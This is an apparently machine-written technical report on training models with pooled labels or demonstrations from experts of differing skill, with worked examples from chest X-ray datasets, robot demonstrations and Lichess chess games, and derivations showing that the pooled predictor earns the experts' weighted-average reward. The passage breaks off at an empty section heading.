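# Training on pooled labels from annotators and demonstrators of differing quality

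## What does it mean to train on pooled labels of differing quality?

Machine-learning models often learn from answers given by many people, some of whom answer better than others. Training on pooled labels means putting all the answers into one training set and fitting a single model to them, without identifying who gave each answer. The model might end up about as good as a typical contributor, as good as the best one, or better than all of them. The result depends on who answered what, what kinds of mistakes they made, and how one draws answers from the finished model.

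### Three cases

Radiology is a natural first example because hospitals usually have several good but imperfect readers. *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020) presents 18,000 chest X-rays from two Vietnamese hospitals, labelled by 17 radiologists for 28 findings and diagnoses. Three radiologists read each of the 15,000 training scans independently, with no other information about the patient. The released file keeps all three readings, each with a code for the radiologist who made it. Three radiologists also read each of the 3,000 test scans, but two more experienced radiologists then reviewed the readings, discussed the disagreements and settled a final label. A model trained on the 15,000 scans without the radiologist codes is trained on pooled labels.

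All 17 of those radiologists had at least eight years' experience. Multusch, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Radiologist Experience on AI Annotation Quality in Chest Radiographs*, tested a wider range. Five medical students, five junior radiologists and five senior ones all outlined the same structures on the same 53 X-rays. Each outline was scored by its overlap with one that three senior radiologists had agreed on, where 1 is a perfect match. For the cloudy patches that pneumonia leaves in the lung, students averaged 0.516 and seniors 0.631. The gap was much smaller for easy structures such as the heart. Years of experience were a rough guide to skill, since the reader with by far the most experience scored only about average among the qualified readers on most structures.

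In robotics the "labels" are whole recordings of someone doing a task. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, built a benchmark called robomimic. Six people steered robot arms by remote control, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. In the task called Can, the arm moves a drinks can from a large bin to a smaller one; in Square, it picks up a square nut and places it on a rod. Two of the operators were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and the benchmark sorts their recordings into "better", "okay" and "worse". Less skilled operators miss grasps, move the arm unsteadily and take longer. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, found that "worse" demonstrations of Square last 1.93 times as long as "better" ones on average. They also point out that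 DROID, another robot dataset, pools recordings from many operators.

The third case, the archive of the free chess server Lichess, is far larger. It contains 7,949,495,674 standard rated games played from January 2013 to June 2026, with both players' ratings in each game record. The same files include games by beginners and masters. Strong players blunder too. In the sample game on the archive's page, a player rated 2100, with under twenty seconds on the clock, makes a knight move that worsens their position by the equivalent of about three pawns, by a chess engine's estimate. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in games from this archive. The models received the moves and results of the games but not the ratings, so the data didn't label any move as a weak or strong player's.

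The contributors can also be programs. Mandlekar's team also made datasets by saving copies of a reinforcement learning agent at regular points during training and recording 300 attempts by each copy, including the clumsy early ones.

### The terms

In this literature, an *expert* is any source of training labels or demonstrations, whatever its skill, so the medical students above and a chess beginner are both experts. An *annotator* is an expert who provides labels, and a *demonstrator* is one who provides sequences of actions. *Pooling* means combining data from several experts into one training set that doesn't identify who produced what.

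Expert i has an *answer distribution* f_i(y|x), the probability that this expert gives answer y to an input x, such as a scan. If the second radiologist would report pneumonia on seven out of ten viewings of the same borderline scan x, then f_2(pneumonia|x) = 0.7. Probabilities are needed because people do not always give the same answer to the same input. Multusch and colleagues had every reader repeat the whole session after four weeks to measure this inconsistency.

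The *input distribution*, p(x), describes how often each input occurs. About 71% of the VinDr-CXR training scans are normal, against 68% of the test scans. Zhang and colleagues assume that all experts face the same input distribution, and the VinDr-CXR team came close to this by shuffling the images before handing them out. The assumption can easily fail when experts specialise. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, imagines a pool in which a paediatric radiologist labels the children's scans and a veterinary radiologist labels the animals'. Each expert then sees only some of the inputs, presumably the ones they read best.

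A *reward*, r(x, y), is a number that scores an answer to an input. An expert's own reward is the average score over the test inputs:

$$R(f_i) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim f_i(\cdot|x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

An expert's quality is the average reward their answers earn over many randomly drawn test inputs. With X-rays, the reward could be 1 for agreeing with the panel's final label and 0 for anything else. The choice of reward can change who counts as good, and by how much. Robomimic scores an attempt 1 if it completes the task within a time limit and 0 if it does not. Guo and colleagues found that 13 of the 100 "worse" demonstrations of Square run past the 25-second limit. All 13 would score 0 under that limit, including any that end with the nut on the rod, which would score 1 if the limit were long enough.

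*Cross-entropy training* is the standard way to fit a model to labels. The model gives each possible answer a probability, and the penalty on a training example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded label. A model that puts 0.9 on "yes" gets a penalty of about 0.11 when the label is "yes" and about 2.30 when it is "no". The penalty doesn't depend on the reward, so a wrong label counts as much as a right one. With enough data, the best fit is a weighted average of the experts' answer distributions, called the *pooled predictor*.

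*Temperature* is a setting that controls how a model draws answers from its probabilities. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 at temperature 1, "yes" rises to about 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and above 0.999 at 0.1. Near 0, the model almost always gives its most likely answer.

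Tasks that unfold over time need three more terms, and *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives their standard definitions. A *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In chess, the state is the position and the action is the move. The *return* is the total reward over a whole sequence of actions, though Burnwal and colleagues, like many authors, shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step. If a robot receives a reward of 1 for getting the can into the right bin and nothing along the way, its return without this shrinking is 1 or 0. *Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to predict the demonstrators' actions, using the same cross-entropy penalty as before with actions in place of labels. For example, if most operators closed the gripper when it was just above the can, the cloned policy learns to give closing a high probability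 there.

A wrong action in a sequence changes the next state, unlike a wrong label on an X-ray, which has no effect on the next X-ray. A cloned policy can therefore drift into situations that no demonstrator recorded.

### Quality and taste

Two experts can disagree because one is worse at the task or because they judge by different standards. A radiologist who overlooks a broken collarbone has made a mistake, but two readers who disagree about whether a joke is offensive may both have answered well. In both cases the training data contain different labels for the same input, but asking which expert is better makes sense only in the first.

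Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish annotation errors, which come from carelessness, misread instructions or a faulty interface, from human label variation, which is legitimate disagreement. Such variation is common. They cite an analysis of two datasets in which people compared chatbot replies. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), dataset builders have traditionally assumed that each item has one correct label and used aggregation to remove disagreement as noise, but researchers increasingly question this practice.

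Whoever commissions the labels partly decides whether a common standard exists. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes a prescriptive approach, in which annotators apply one belief set out in written guidelines, from a descriptive approach, in which they are invited to record their own beliefs. Hate speech is subjective, but an annotator who departs from prescriptive guidelines has made an error by those guidelines, so some annotators can still be called better than others.

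Telling an annotator's habitual errors from a difference of outlook requires information from outside the pool of labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) argues that a single shared truth becomes harder to defend when disagreement follows stable tendencies of particular annotators rather than random fluctuation. Stable disagreement does seem to be a warning sign, but it can't settle the matter alone, because a radiologist who misses the same kind of small nodule every time also has a stable tendency and is wrong.

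The same distinction applies to sequential tasks. Burnwal and colleagues list demonstrators of varying performance separately from demonstrators with distinct patterns of behaviour, such as crawling, walking and trotting. Demonstrators may also have different goals, and then pooling can cause problems that more data will not fix. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) considers experts who each balance several objectives so that no other policy does better on one without doing worse on another. The average of two such policies may not have this property. For example, if one driver cares about speed and another about fuel, a policy that copies one or the other at random at every junction could easily be slower and use more fuel than a steady compromise, even with infinite data.

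The rest of this report concerns differences of quality, where all the experts share a standard for which answers are better but meet it to different degrees. The three opening cases fit this description because each has a check outside the training labels: the panel's final reading, whether the can is in the bin, and the result of the game. Such checks may be imperfect, since five radiologists can agree on a wrong diagnosis. Two chess players with different styles may also both be playing well, so quality and taste are harder to separate in the data than in the definitions. Preference comparisons, where an annotator picks the better of two replies, belong here only to the extent that one reply really is better.

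### Annotators A, B and C

To compare the possible results, suppose three annotators answer yes/no questions, each with one right answer. A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 60%. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so their average rewards are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Each annotator labels an equal, randomly assigned share of the questions.

These percentages could reflect two kinds of error. If A makes *random errors*, A has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, and would probably get a missed question right on a second try. If A makes *fixed errors*, A is always right on nine-tenths of the questions and always wrong on the rest. A's reward is 0.9 either way, but the answer distribution f_A differs. With random errors, f_A gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on every question. With fixed errors, that probability is 1 on nine-tenths of them and 0 on the rest. The basic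 version of the example assumes that all errors are random and that one annotator's errors are independent of another's.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a similar method for demonstrations in *Imitating the Imperfect*. They give each demonstrator a number between 0 and 1, the probability that any given recorded state and action came from the optimal policy. The learner does not know these numbers in advance. Their example is driving data from people of widely varying skill. Using one number per person is a simplification, both in their model and in the example of A, B and C, because differences between people can depend on the task. The X-ray readers, for instance, differed a good deal on pneumonia but hardly at all on the heart.

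Training a model on the pooled answers and testing it on new questions of the same kind can have three different outcomes.

- The model matches the average expert. The average of 90, 80 and 60 is about 76.7%, so this model is worse than A and also worse than B. Given enough of A's labels, it would have been better to throw the others away.
- The model matches the best expert, at 90%. Pooling has then done no harm, although the model had no way of knowing that A was the one to copy.
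- The model beats the best expert, with anything above 90%. Zhang and colleagues call this *transcendence*, and define it as a trained model earning more reward than every expert in its data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes three ways in which it can come about, of which the cancelling-out of uncorrelated errors is one.

Cunningham describes four standards that "better than humans" can refer to. The lowest is the average error of the individual humans, which corresponds to the first outcome here. The second is the error of their averaged answer, though he notes that this may be larger or smaller than the best individual's error. The third is the error of the best human, which corresponds to the second outcome. The highest takes the best human on each question separately. In the example, this standard is 99.2% accuracy, because the probability that A, B and C are all wrong on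 a question is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.8%.

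## What predictor does training on pooled labels produce?

Cross-entropy training on pooled labels gives a model that reproduces the label proportions in its data. If 81% of the labels on some question are "yes", the best-fitting model gives "yes" a probability of 0.81. Experts who labelled that question more often have more influence on that probability.

### The derivation

Suppose one draws a single example at random from the pooled dataset. Expert i supplied it with probability w_i, which is that expert's share of the data. An example from expert i has input x with probability p_i(x), that expert's own input distribution, and then answer y with probability f_i(y|x). The product of these three numbers is the probability that expert i supplied this input with this answer. The learner sees only the sum over all the experts:

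$$D(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(x)\, f_i(y|x)$$

The model predicts answers from inputs, so the relevant quantity is the distribution of answers among the examples with input x. Dividing D(x,y) by the total probability of x gives the pooled predictor:

$$\bar f(y|x) = \sum_i g(i|x)\, f_i(y|x), \qquad g(i|x) = \frac{w_i\, p_i(x)}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j(x)}$$

The source weight g(i|x) is the probability that a training example with input x came from expert i. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to w_i p_i(x), where w_i is the prior probability that an example came from expert i and p_i(x) is how often that expert encounters input x. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* uses this mixture for experts who each contribute the same amount of data, so the w_i cancel.

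It remains to show that training finds this predictor. If the model gives answer y a probability of q(y|x), its average penalty at input x is

$$-\sum_y \bar f(y|x)\log q(y|x) \;=\; -\sum_y \bar f(y|x)\log \bar f(y|x) \;+\; \sum_y \bar f(y|x)\log\frac{\bar f(y|x)}{q(y|x)}$$

The first term on the right does not contain q, so training cannot change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(f̄‖q), a standard measure of how badly q matches f̄. It is never negative, because log t is at most t − 1 for any positive t, and it is zero only when q equals f̄. The pooled predictor f̄ is therefore the single best fit at every input that occurs in training.

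Zhang and colleagues work with the simplest version, in which the experts share an input distribution and a randomly chosen one labels each input. The p_i(x) then cancel as well, and with k experts every source weight is 1/k:

$$\bar f(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

They note that the result is the same when every expert labels every input. If the experts share an input distribution but contribute different numbers of labels, the weights are still constant across inputs, but each equals that expert's share of the labels, w_i. An expert who supplies half the labels gets half the weight on every input, however careless they are.

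### One question in numbers

Now suppose that annotators A, B and C contribute unequally, and that one question, whose right answer is "yes", appears repeatedly in the data.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in the whole dataset | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Labels on this question | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 |
| Source weight on this question | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Probability of answering "yes" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | |
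| Expected "yes" labels | 90 | 48 | 24 | 162 |

Bayes' rule gives the same source weights as counting. A supplies 20% of the dataset, and 5% of A's labels are for this question, which gives 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The same calculation gives 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 for B and 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.004 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 0.02, gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The pooled predictor is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.81, or 162 labels out of 200. Weighting the annotators by their overall shares would have given 0.72, which is wrong for this question because A answers it unusually often.

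A model that assigns the right answer a probability of 0.81 has an average penalty of about 0.486 on these labels. A model that copied A, the most accurate annotator, would assign it 0.9 and have an average penalty of 0.523. At 0.99, the average penalty would be 0.883. Training on these labels therefore lowers the probability a model assigns to the right answer whenever that probability rises above 0.81.

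The 0.81 also doesn't show where the disagreement came from. If A and B always answered "yes" to this question and C always made the error of answering "no", 160 of the 200 labels would be "yes" and the model would predict 0.80. The labels for this question alone wouldn't distinguish that case from one where each annotator sometimes answers "yes" and sometimes "no".

### Demonstrations

Behaviour cloning gives the same formula, with states in place of inputs and actions in place of answers. In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) write the cloned policy as the sum of the demonstrators' policies, each weighted by the probability that its demonstrator was the one who reached the current state. Whoever hands out X-rays decides who labels which images, but demonstrators' own actions determine which states they reach, so the weights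 depend partly on skill. Presumably, most recordings of what to do after a miss come from operators who often miss the can, so a cloned policy would mostly imitate them in that situation.

Overall, the cloned policy visits each state as often as the mix of demonstrators does, if later visits are discounted by a constant factor per step. It can still follow routes that appear nowhere in the data. Ghugare and colleagues show this with a world of five states and two demonstrators whose routes share a state. Neither demonstrator ever goes from state 2 to state 4, but the cloned policy sometimes does, because it can reach the shared state along one demonstrator's route and leave along the other's. Each demonstrator follows one policy for a whole recording, whereas the cloned policy chooses each action based only on the current state.

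### The mean action under squared error

In driving and robotics, an action is often a quantity, such as a steering angle, and many systems train on squared error instead of cross-entropy. Squared error is the square of the difference between the predicted action and the recorded one. In each state, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean of the recorded actions, so the model outputs a weighted average of the demonstrators' mean actions.

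Suppose two drivers supply equal amounts of data, and both meet a fallen branch in the middle of the lane. One always passes a metre to the left of it and the other a metre to the right. A model that predicts "one metre left" has a squared error of 0 on half the examples and 4 on the other half, an average of 2. A model that predicts "straight ahead" has a squared error of 1 on every example. Training to minimise squared error therefore produces a model that drives into the branch, although both drivers are good. Cross-entropy training over the choices left, straight and right would give left and right a probability of 0.5 each and straight a probability of 0.

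Robotics has many cases where averaging two workable actions can produce a bad one. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a gripper can approach an object from either side, but the average of the two approaches may be a bad path. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot arm that can reach the same point with its joints in quite different positions. The average of two such positions may not reach the point. They add that a model which predicts a single bell curve over actions has the same problem, even though it trains on log-probabilities. The curve has only one peak, and the best place for its centre is again the mean.

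The benefit of predicting a distribution instead of one action depends on the data. In *Diffusion-2BC*, Machado and Antonelo (2026) tested a diffusion method on Claw, a benchmark in which one input has several valid actions. Diffusion turns random noise into an action step by step, so repeated runs can give different actions. The method cut the average error by about 85% compared with squared-error cloning, but by only about 10% compared with an ordinary diffusion model, so most of the gain evidently came from predicting a distribution. But Datres and colleagues found few cases of several distinct actions for the same observation in standard simulated robot benchmarks, and squared-error models remained competitive on them.

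Squared error is harmless when the output is a probability. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the model learns to predict the mean label, which is 0.81 for the question in the table, the same as with cross-entropy.

### Majority-vote labels

A dataset builder can also collect several labels for each question and train only on the majority answer. Cross-entropy training then fits the distribution of majority answers. Suppose A, B and C each label a question once, with independent random errors. The majority is right if all three are right (0.432) or if exactly two are (0.288 + 0.108 + 0.048), for a total probability of 0.876. Training on all three individual labels would give the right answer a probability of 0.767.

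Taking a majority vote before training moves the model's probability towards the more common answer, even if it is wrong. If three annotators each have a 40% chance of being right on a question, the vote is right only 35% of the time. When their errors are fixed, the vote is the same every time, so the model's probability for the right answer goes to 0 or 1.

### Averaging probabilities or log-probabilities

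The literature on combining forecasts calls a weighted average of probabilities a *linear pool*. Its main rival, the *logarithmic pool*, averages the logarithms of the probabilities, undoes the logarithm and rescales the results to sum to 1. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, define the two for forecasts p_i with weights w_i as

$$p_{\text{lin}}(y) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(y), \qquad p_{\text{log}}(y) = c\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}$$

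where c is the rescaling constant. The logarithmic pool is thus a kind of product, and one source that considers an answer nearly impossible can pull the result down a long way.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes two weather models that give an extreme event probabilities of 0.1% and 20%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives about 10%. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds against the event, 999 to 1 and 4 to 1, which is about 63 to 1, or a probability of 1.6%. In the example, the 0.1% comes from the better-informed model, so 10% is far too high. If it came from an overconfident model instead, the logarithmic pool would give the worse estimate. A source that gave exactly 0% would also force the logarithmic pool to 0%, whatever probability the other source gave.

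Training on pooled labels produces the linear pool. According to *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the linear pool P minimises the weighted sum of KL(P_i‖P), while the logarithmic pool minimises the weighted sum of KL(P‖P_i). Cross-entropy training minimises the first sum, because it scores the model on answers that the experts gave. The loss is high when the model gives almost no probability to something one expert often says, so the best fit covers every expert's answers.

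Training on the cross-entropy penalty gives the linear pool, but Neyman and Roughgarden pair the logarithmic pool with the logarithmic scoring rule, which is the same penalty with its sign reversed. The results differ because training scores the model's prediction against the labels, whereas Neyman and Roughgarden choose the pooled forecast that, if it were the truth, would make the experts' forecasts least wrong.

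Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that averaging probabilities, known as the linear pool, is correct when a hidden variable selects which of several sources applies. Pooled labels fit this description exactly, with the labeller's identity as the hidden variable, so the linear pool correctly predicts the next label. Estimating the truth can require a different rule. If two sources start from the same even prior and report well-calibrated probabilities based on independent evidence, the correct rule is to multiply their odds. In the paper's example, reports of 0.3 and 0.8 combine to 0.63 this way, compared with an average of 0.55.

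One can still build a logarithmic pool by training a separate model for each expert and averaging the models' log-probabilities, but this requires knowing which expert gave each label. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites evidence that such pools do very well on real forecasts.

### Inferring the author from the history

In all these formulas, x stands for everything the model receives. For an X-ray model that is one image, but a language model receives all the text so far, and Zhang and colleagues' chess models receive all the moves so far. The history contains clues about who is writing or playing. If one author produces the whole text y_1, …, y_t, Bayes' rule gives

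$$g(i|y_1,\dots,y_t) \;\propto\; w_i \prod_{s=1}^{t} f_i(y_s|y_1,\dots,y_{s-1})$$

An expert's weight grows whenever that expert was more likely than the others to produce the next word or move.

Suppose half the games in a dataset come from strong players, who blunder on 2% of their moves, and half from weak players, who blunder on 10%. Before the player has moved, the predicted chance of a blunder is 6%. Ten moves without a blunder raise the probability that the player is strong from 0.5 to 0.70 and lower the predicted chance of a blunder to 4.4%. If the eleventh move is a blunder, the probability that the player is strong falls to 0.32, and the predicted chance of another blunder rises to 7.4%. The pooled predictor therefore predicts more blunders after a blunder. In principle this applies to the model's own moves too, since they become part of the history it continues.

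*Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) makes this inference explicitly. It uses a separate model for each skill level, assigns a game to the model that gives the moves so far the highest probability, and predicts the player's moves with that model alone. This is a cruder version of Bayes' rule that gives all the weight to the most likely level.

Ordinary training seems to produce a similar estimate without any instruction to do so. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained models on the move text of 16 million Lichess games. Karvonen fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model, against 69.3% on a model of the same size with random weights. The test excluded players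 rated in between, who would have been harder to classify. When Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, the probe put 99.4% of them in the low-skill group, and the model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. The strange positions may explain some of that drop, but a drop is also what one would expect from a model that continues bad play with more bad play.

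Two theoretical studies compare trained models with the exact Bayesian answer. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) generates documents from a fixed set of topics, which stand in for experts. Each topic has its own word frequencies, and the model is never told which topic a document has. The best predictor is a weighted average of the topics' word frequencies, with weights that depend on the words so far. The weight on a wrong topic shrinks exponentially as the document goes on, so the number of words needed to identify the topic grows only with the logarithm of the number of topics.

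Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained transformers on unlabeled sequences drawn equally from three families of random processes. They compared the models with the exact Bayesian mixture, which updates the weight on each family as symbols arrive. After four symbols, two-layer models were about 0.02 bits per symbol worse than the mixture, and four-layer models were 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits worse in two runs. The sources were artificial and real authors are messier, but the experiment shows that standard training can find these shifting weights almost exactly.

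Constant weights of 1/k therefore poorly describe a chess model in the middle of a game. Strong and weak players produce different histories, so their input distributions differ once the input includes the moves so far. History also helps in the fallen branch example. A policy that picks a side at random from the current view alone may pick the other side at the next step, while one that also receives its recent actions can infer that it is imitating the driver who goes left. Many robot policies get a similar effect by predicting a short run of actions at once.

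### What the derivation assumes

The result is exact only if the learner has unlimited data and can fit any function, and its optimiser finds the best fit. Zhang and colleagues say they assume this idealised setting, which real training departs from in several ways.

With 200 labels on one question, the number of "yes" labels would typically be between about 151 and 173, rather than exactly 162. Most datasets have far fewer labels per question. VinDr-CXR has three readings per training scan, and in chess most positions after the opening never recur. If each question has only one label, a flexible enough model could memorise it and give it a probability of 1, which would reduce the training penalty to zero without bringing the model close to the pooled predictor. To approximate the pooled predictor on new inputs, the model has to combine labels from similar inputs.

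The predictor also depends on the number of sources. Cagnetta and Christensen calculate that a model learns the individual topics only when the number of words in its training text is much larger than the number of topics times the vocabulary size. A small transformer came close to the exact mixture with 32 topics, but with 8,192 it behaved like a much simpler predictor that counts how often each word has appeared in the current document. By analogy, a model trained on thousands of contributors might adapt to the style of a text without learning what any one contributor is like. Real contributors have much more in common than randomly generated topics do, so the model may need less data in practice.

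A model can also lose some of the experts' answers because it is too inflexible or imperfectly optimised. The single bell curve is an extreme case of too little flexibility. Datres and colleagues show that even diffusion-type models cover many widely separated actions poorly if the function that turns noise into actions is too smooth. Machado and Antonelo note that a network trained on squared error may settle on one of the demonstrated actions instead of the mean. In the fallen-branch example, this failure to reach the mean would help, because the car would go round the branch.

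Finally, the derivation covers only inputs that some expert labelled. On any other input, the training penalty does not constrain the model's answer, which depends on how the model generalises.

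## How does the pooled predictor's reward compare with each expert's?

A pooled predictor earns exactly the weighted average of its experts' rewards if each expert's share of the labels is the same on every input and the model samples its answers at temperature 1. It therefore does better than any expert below that average, but never better than the best one. A policy cloned from pooled recordings of a sequential task also earns the average return. But if every expert labels every state of the task, the cloned policy can do better or worse than all of them.

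### Why the model earns the average

Zhang and colleagues prove the result for experts with equal shares, as their Proposition 1, and the same argument covers unequal shares. Let w_i be expert i's share, so that the pooled predictor is f̄(y|x) = Σ_i w_i f_i(y|x). At temperature 1 the model gives each answer with exactly this probability. Writing r_x(f) for the expected reward of f on input x, we have

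$$r_x(\bar f) = \sum_y r(x,y)\sum_i w_i f_i(y|x) = \sum_i w_i \sum_y r(x,y) f_i(y|x) = \sum_i w_i\, r_x(f_i)$$

The middle step only swaps the order of the two sums. Averaging over the test inputs then gives

$$R(\bar f) = \sum_i w_i\, R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. It equals the largest only if every contributor is as good as the best. Sampling from the model amounts to picking an expert at random, with probabilities equal to the shares, and giving that expert's answer.

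For A, B and C with equal shares, the formula gives (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3, or 76.7%. The result is the same whether their errors are random or fixed, and whether or not A and B tend to miss the same questions, because neither changes anyone's average reward. Both matter when the model gives its most likely answer instead of sampling. The formula also holds when the test inputs are distributed differently from the training inputs, as long as every test input occurs in training.

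The proof requires a reward that scores one answer at a time. Suppose two annotators have opposite strengths. On half the questions, the first gives the right answer with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and on the other half these probabilities are reversed. Both annotators and the pooled predictor are then right half the time. If we instead score the probabilities themselves with the logarithmic penalty from training, each annotator's average penalty is 1.20 and the pooled predictor's is only 0.69. The pooled predictor therefore forecasts better than either annotator, although its sampled answers are no better than theirs.

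The result also doesn't cover models that output the mean of the experts' answers, as models trained with squared error do. If one reader measures a 22-millimetre nodule as 18 millimetres and another measures it as 26, the mean is exactly right and each reader is off by 4. In the example of the two drivers and the fallen branch, the mean was worse than either driver's choice. In both cases the model gives an answer that no expert gave, and its reward is not an average of theirs.

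Each expert's share of the labels also has to be the same for every input. Zhang and colleagues note that transcendence may be possible without this assumption, but leave the analysis to future work. For example, if the paediatric radiologist labels most of the children's scans, the model mostly copies the better reader on those scans.

### How data shares change the reward

With constant shares, the reward depends only on how good the experts are and how much of the data each supplies. The table shows the running example with three splits, and the difference in percentage points between the pooled predictor and each annotator.

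| Shares of A, B and C | Pooled predictor | Compared with A | Compared with B | Compared with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 76.7% | −13.3 | −3.3 | +16.7 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 69% | −21 | −11 | +9 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 84% | −6 | +4 | +24 |

The gains and losses in each row cancel out when weighted by the experts' shares. The shortfall from the best expert is the sum of each expert's share times their distance from the best. In the second row, B contributes 0.3 × 10 = 3 points of the 21-point shortfall and C contributes 0.6 × 30 = 18. A large amount of mediocre data can therefore reduce the reward more than a small amount of terrible data.

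If a newcomer with reward R_new takes a share s of the enlarged dataset, the pooled reward changes from R_old to

$$(1-s)\,R_{\text{old}} + s\,R_{\text{new}}$$

A new annotator raises the reward only if they are better than the existing average, so whether an annotator helps depends on who is already in the pool. Adding an equal number of B's labels to C's raises the reward from 60% to 70%, but adding the same labels to A's lowers it from 90% to 85%.

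If A and B have equal shares, the reward is 85%. If C then joins with as many labels as each of them, the reward falls to 76.7% for everyone who uses the model. B would have gained 5 points by using the earlier model's answers instead of giving their own, but would lose 3.3 points with the new one. Only C does better with the new model than alone. Adding a fourth annotator who guesses at random, with the same number of labels, would lower the reward to 70%.

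Undoing this takes a lot of good data. If B and C contribute equally and A supplies the rest, A has to supply 75% of the labels to raise the pooled predictor's reward to 85%, and 95% to raise it to 89%.

All these figures assume unlimited data. In practice, removing C's labels also leaves the model with fewer examples. A model trained on 100 labels from A could easily do worse than one trained on 100,000 labels from all three, especially on inputs unlike any that A had seen. The formula gives the reward lost to weak labels when data is unlimited, but not how many labels it takes before that loss outweighs the benefit of more data.

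### Cloning whole recordings

In a sequential task, the source weights vary from state to state, so the proof above does not apply. The cloned policy still earns the average return.

Suppose two drivers record equal numbers of runs on a road with ten bends, and a run earns 1 for each bend it gets past. The careful driver always gets past all ten and earns 10, while the reckless driver always goes off the road at the first bend and earns 0. Half the actions recorded at the first bend are the reckless driver's, so a policy cloned from the pooled runs goes off the road there half the time. Otherwise it gets past all ten bends, because all the data from later bends come from the careful driver. Its average return is therefore 5, halfway between the two drivers' returns.

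The general proof uses *occupancy measures*, which count how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, define the occupancy measure of a policy π as

$$\mu^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)\right]$$

The term in bold is 1 if the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later visits. If the reward for a step depends only on the state and the action, the return is the number of times each thing happens multiplied by what it pays:

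$$V(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\mu^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Let w_i now be demonstrator i's share of the recordings, and μ_i that demonstrator's occupancy measure. In the pooled data, state s and action a occur together in proportion to μ̄(s,a) = Σ_i w_i μ_i(s,a). Behaviour cloning learns how often each action occurs in each state:

$$\bar\pi(a|s) = \frac{\bar\mu(s,a)}{\bar\mu(s)}, \qquad \bar\mu(s)=\sum_a \bar\mu(s,a)$$

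This is the pooled predictor again, with source weights proportional to w_i μ_i(s). The cloned policy copies the demonstrators' choices within each state, but its own actions determine which states it reaches, so we still need to show that it reaches each state as often as in the pooled data.

The number of visits to any state s′ is the number of runs that start there plus the number of arrivals from elsewhere. If runs start in s′ with probability p_0(s′), and action a in state s leads to s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), every policy's occupancy measure satisfies

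$$\mu(s') = p_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,\mu(s,a)$$

Each demonstrator's occupancy satisfies this equation. The equation is linear, so the weighted average μ̄ satisfies it too. Replacing μ̄(s,a) with μ̄(s)π̄(a|s) turns it into the equation for visits by the cloned policy. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, since the difference between two solutions would have to reproduce itself at each step while shrinking by a factor of γ, and only zero can do that. The cloned policy's occupancy is therefore μ̄, and its return is

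$$V(\bar\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,V(\pi_i)$$

As with labels, this average cannot exceed the best demonstrator's return.

The cloned policy can still produce individual runs better than any in the data. Suppose a task has two stages, each worth one point, and both demonstrators pass through the same state between them. One demonstrator always scores only in the first stage and the other only in the second, so each earns 1 in every run. In each stage, the cloned policy copies one of them at random. It earns 2 in a quarter of its runs, 1 in half and 0 in a quarter, so its average is also 1.

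### Where the average-return result comes from

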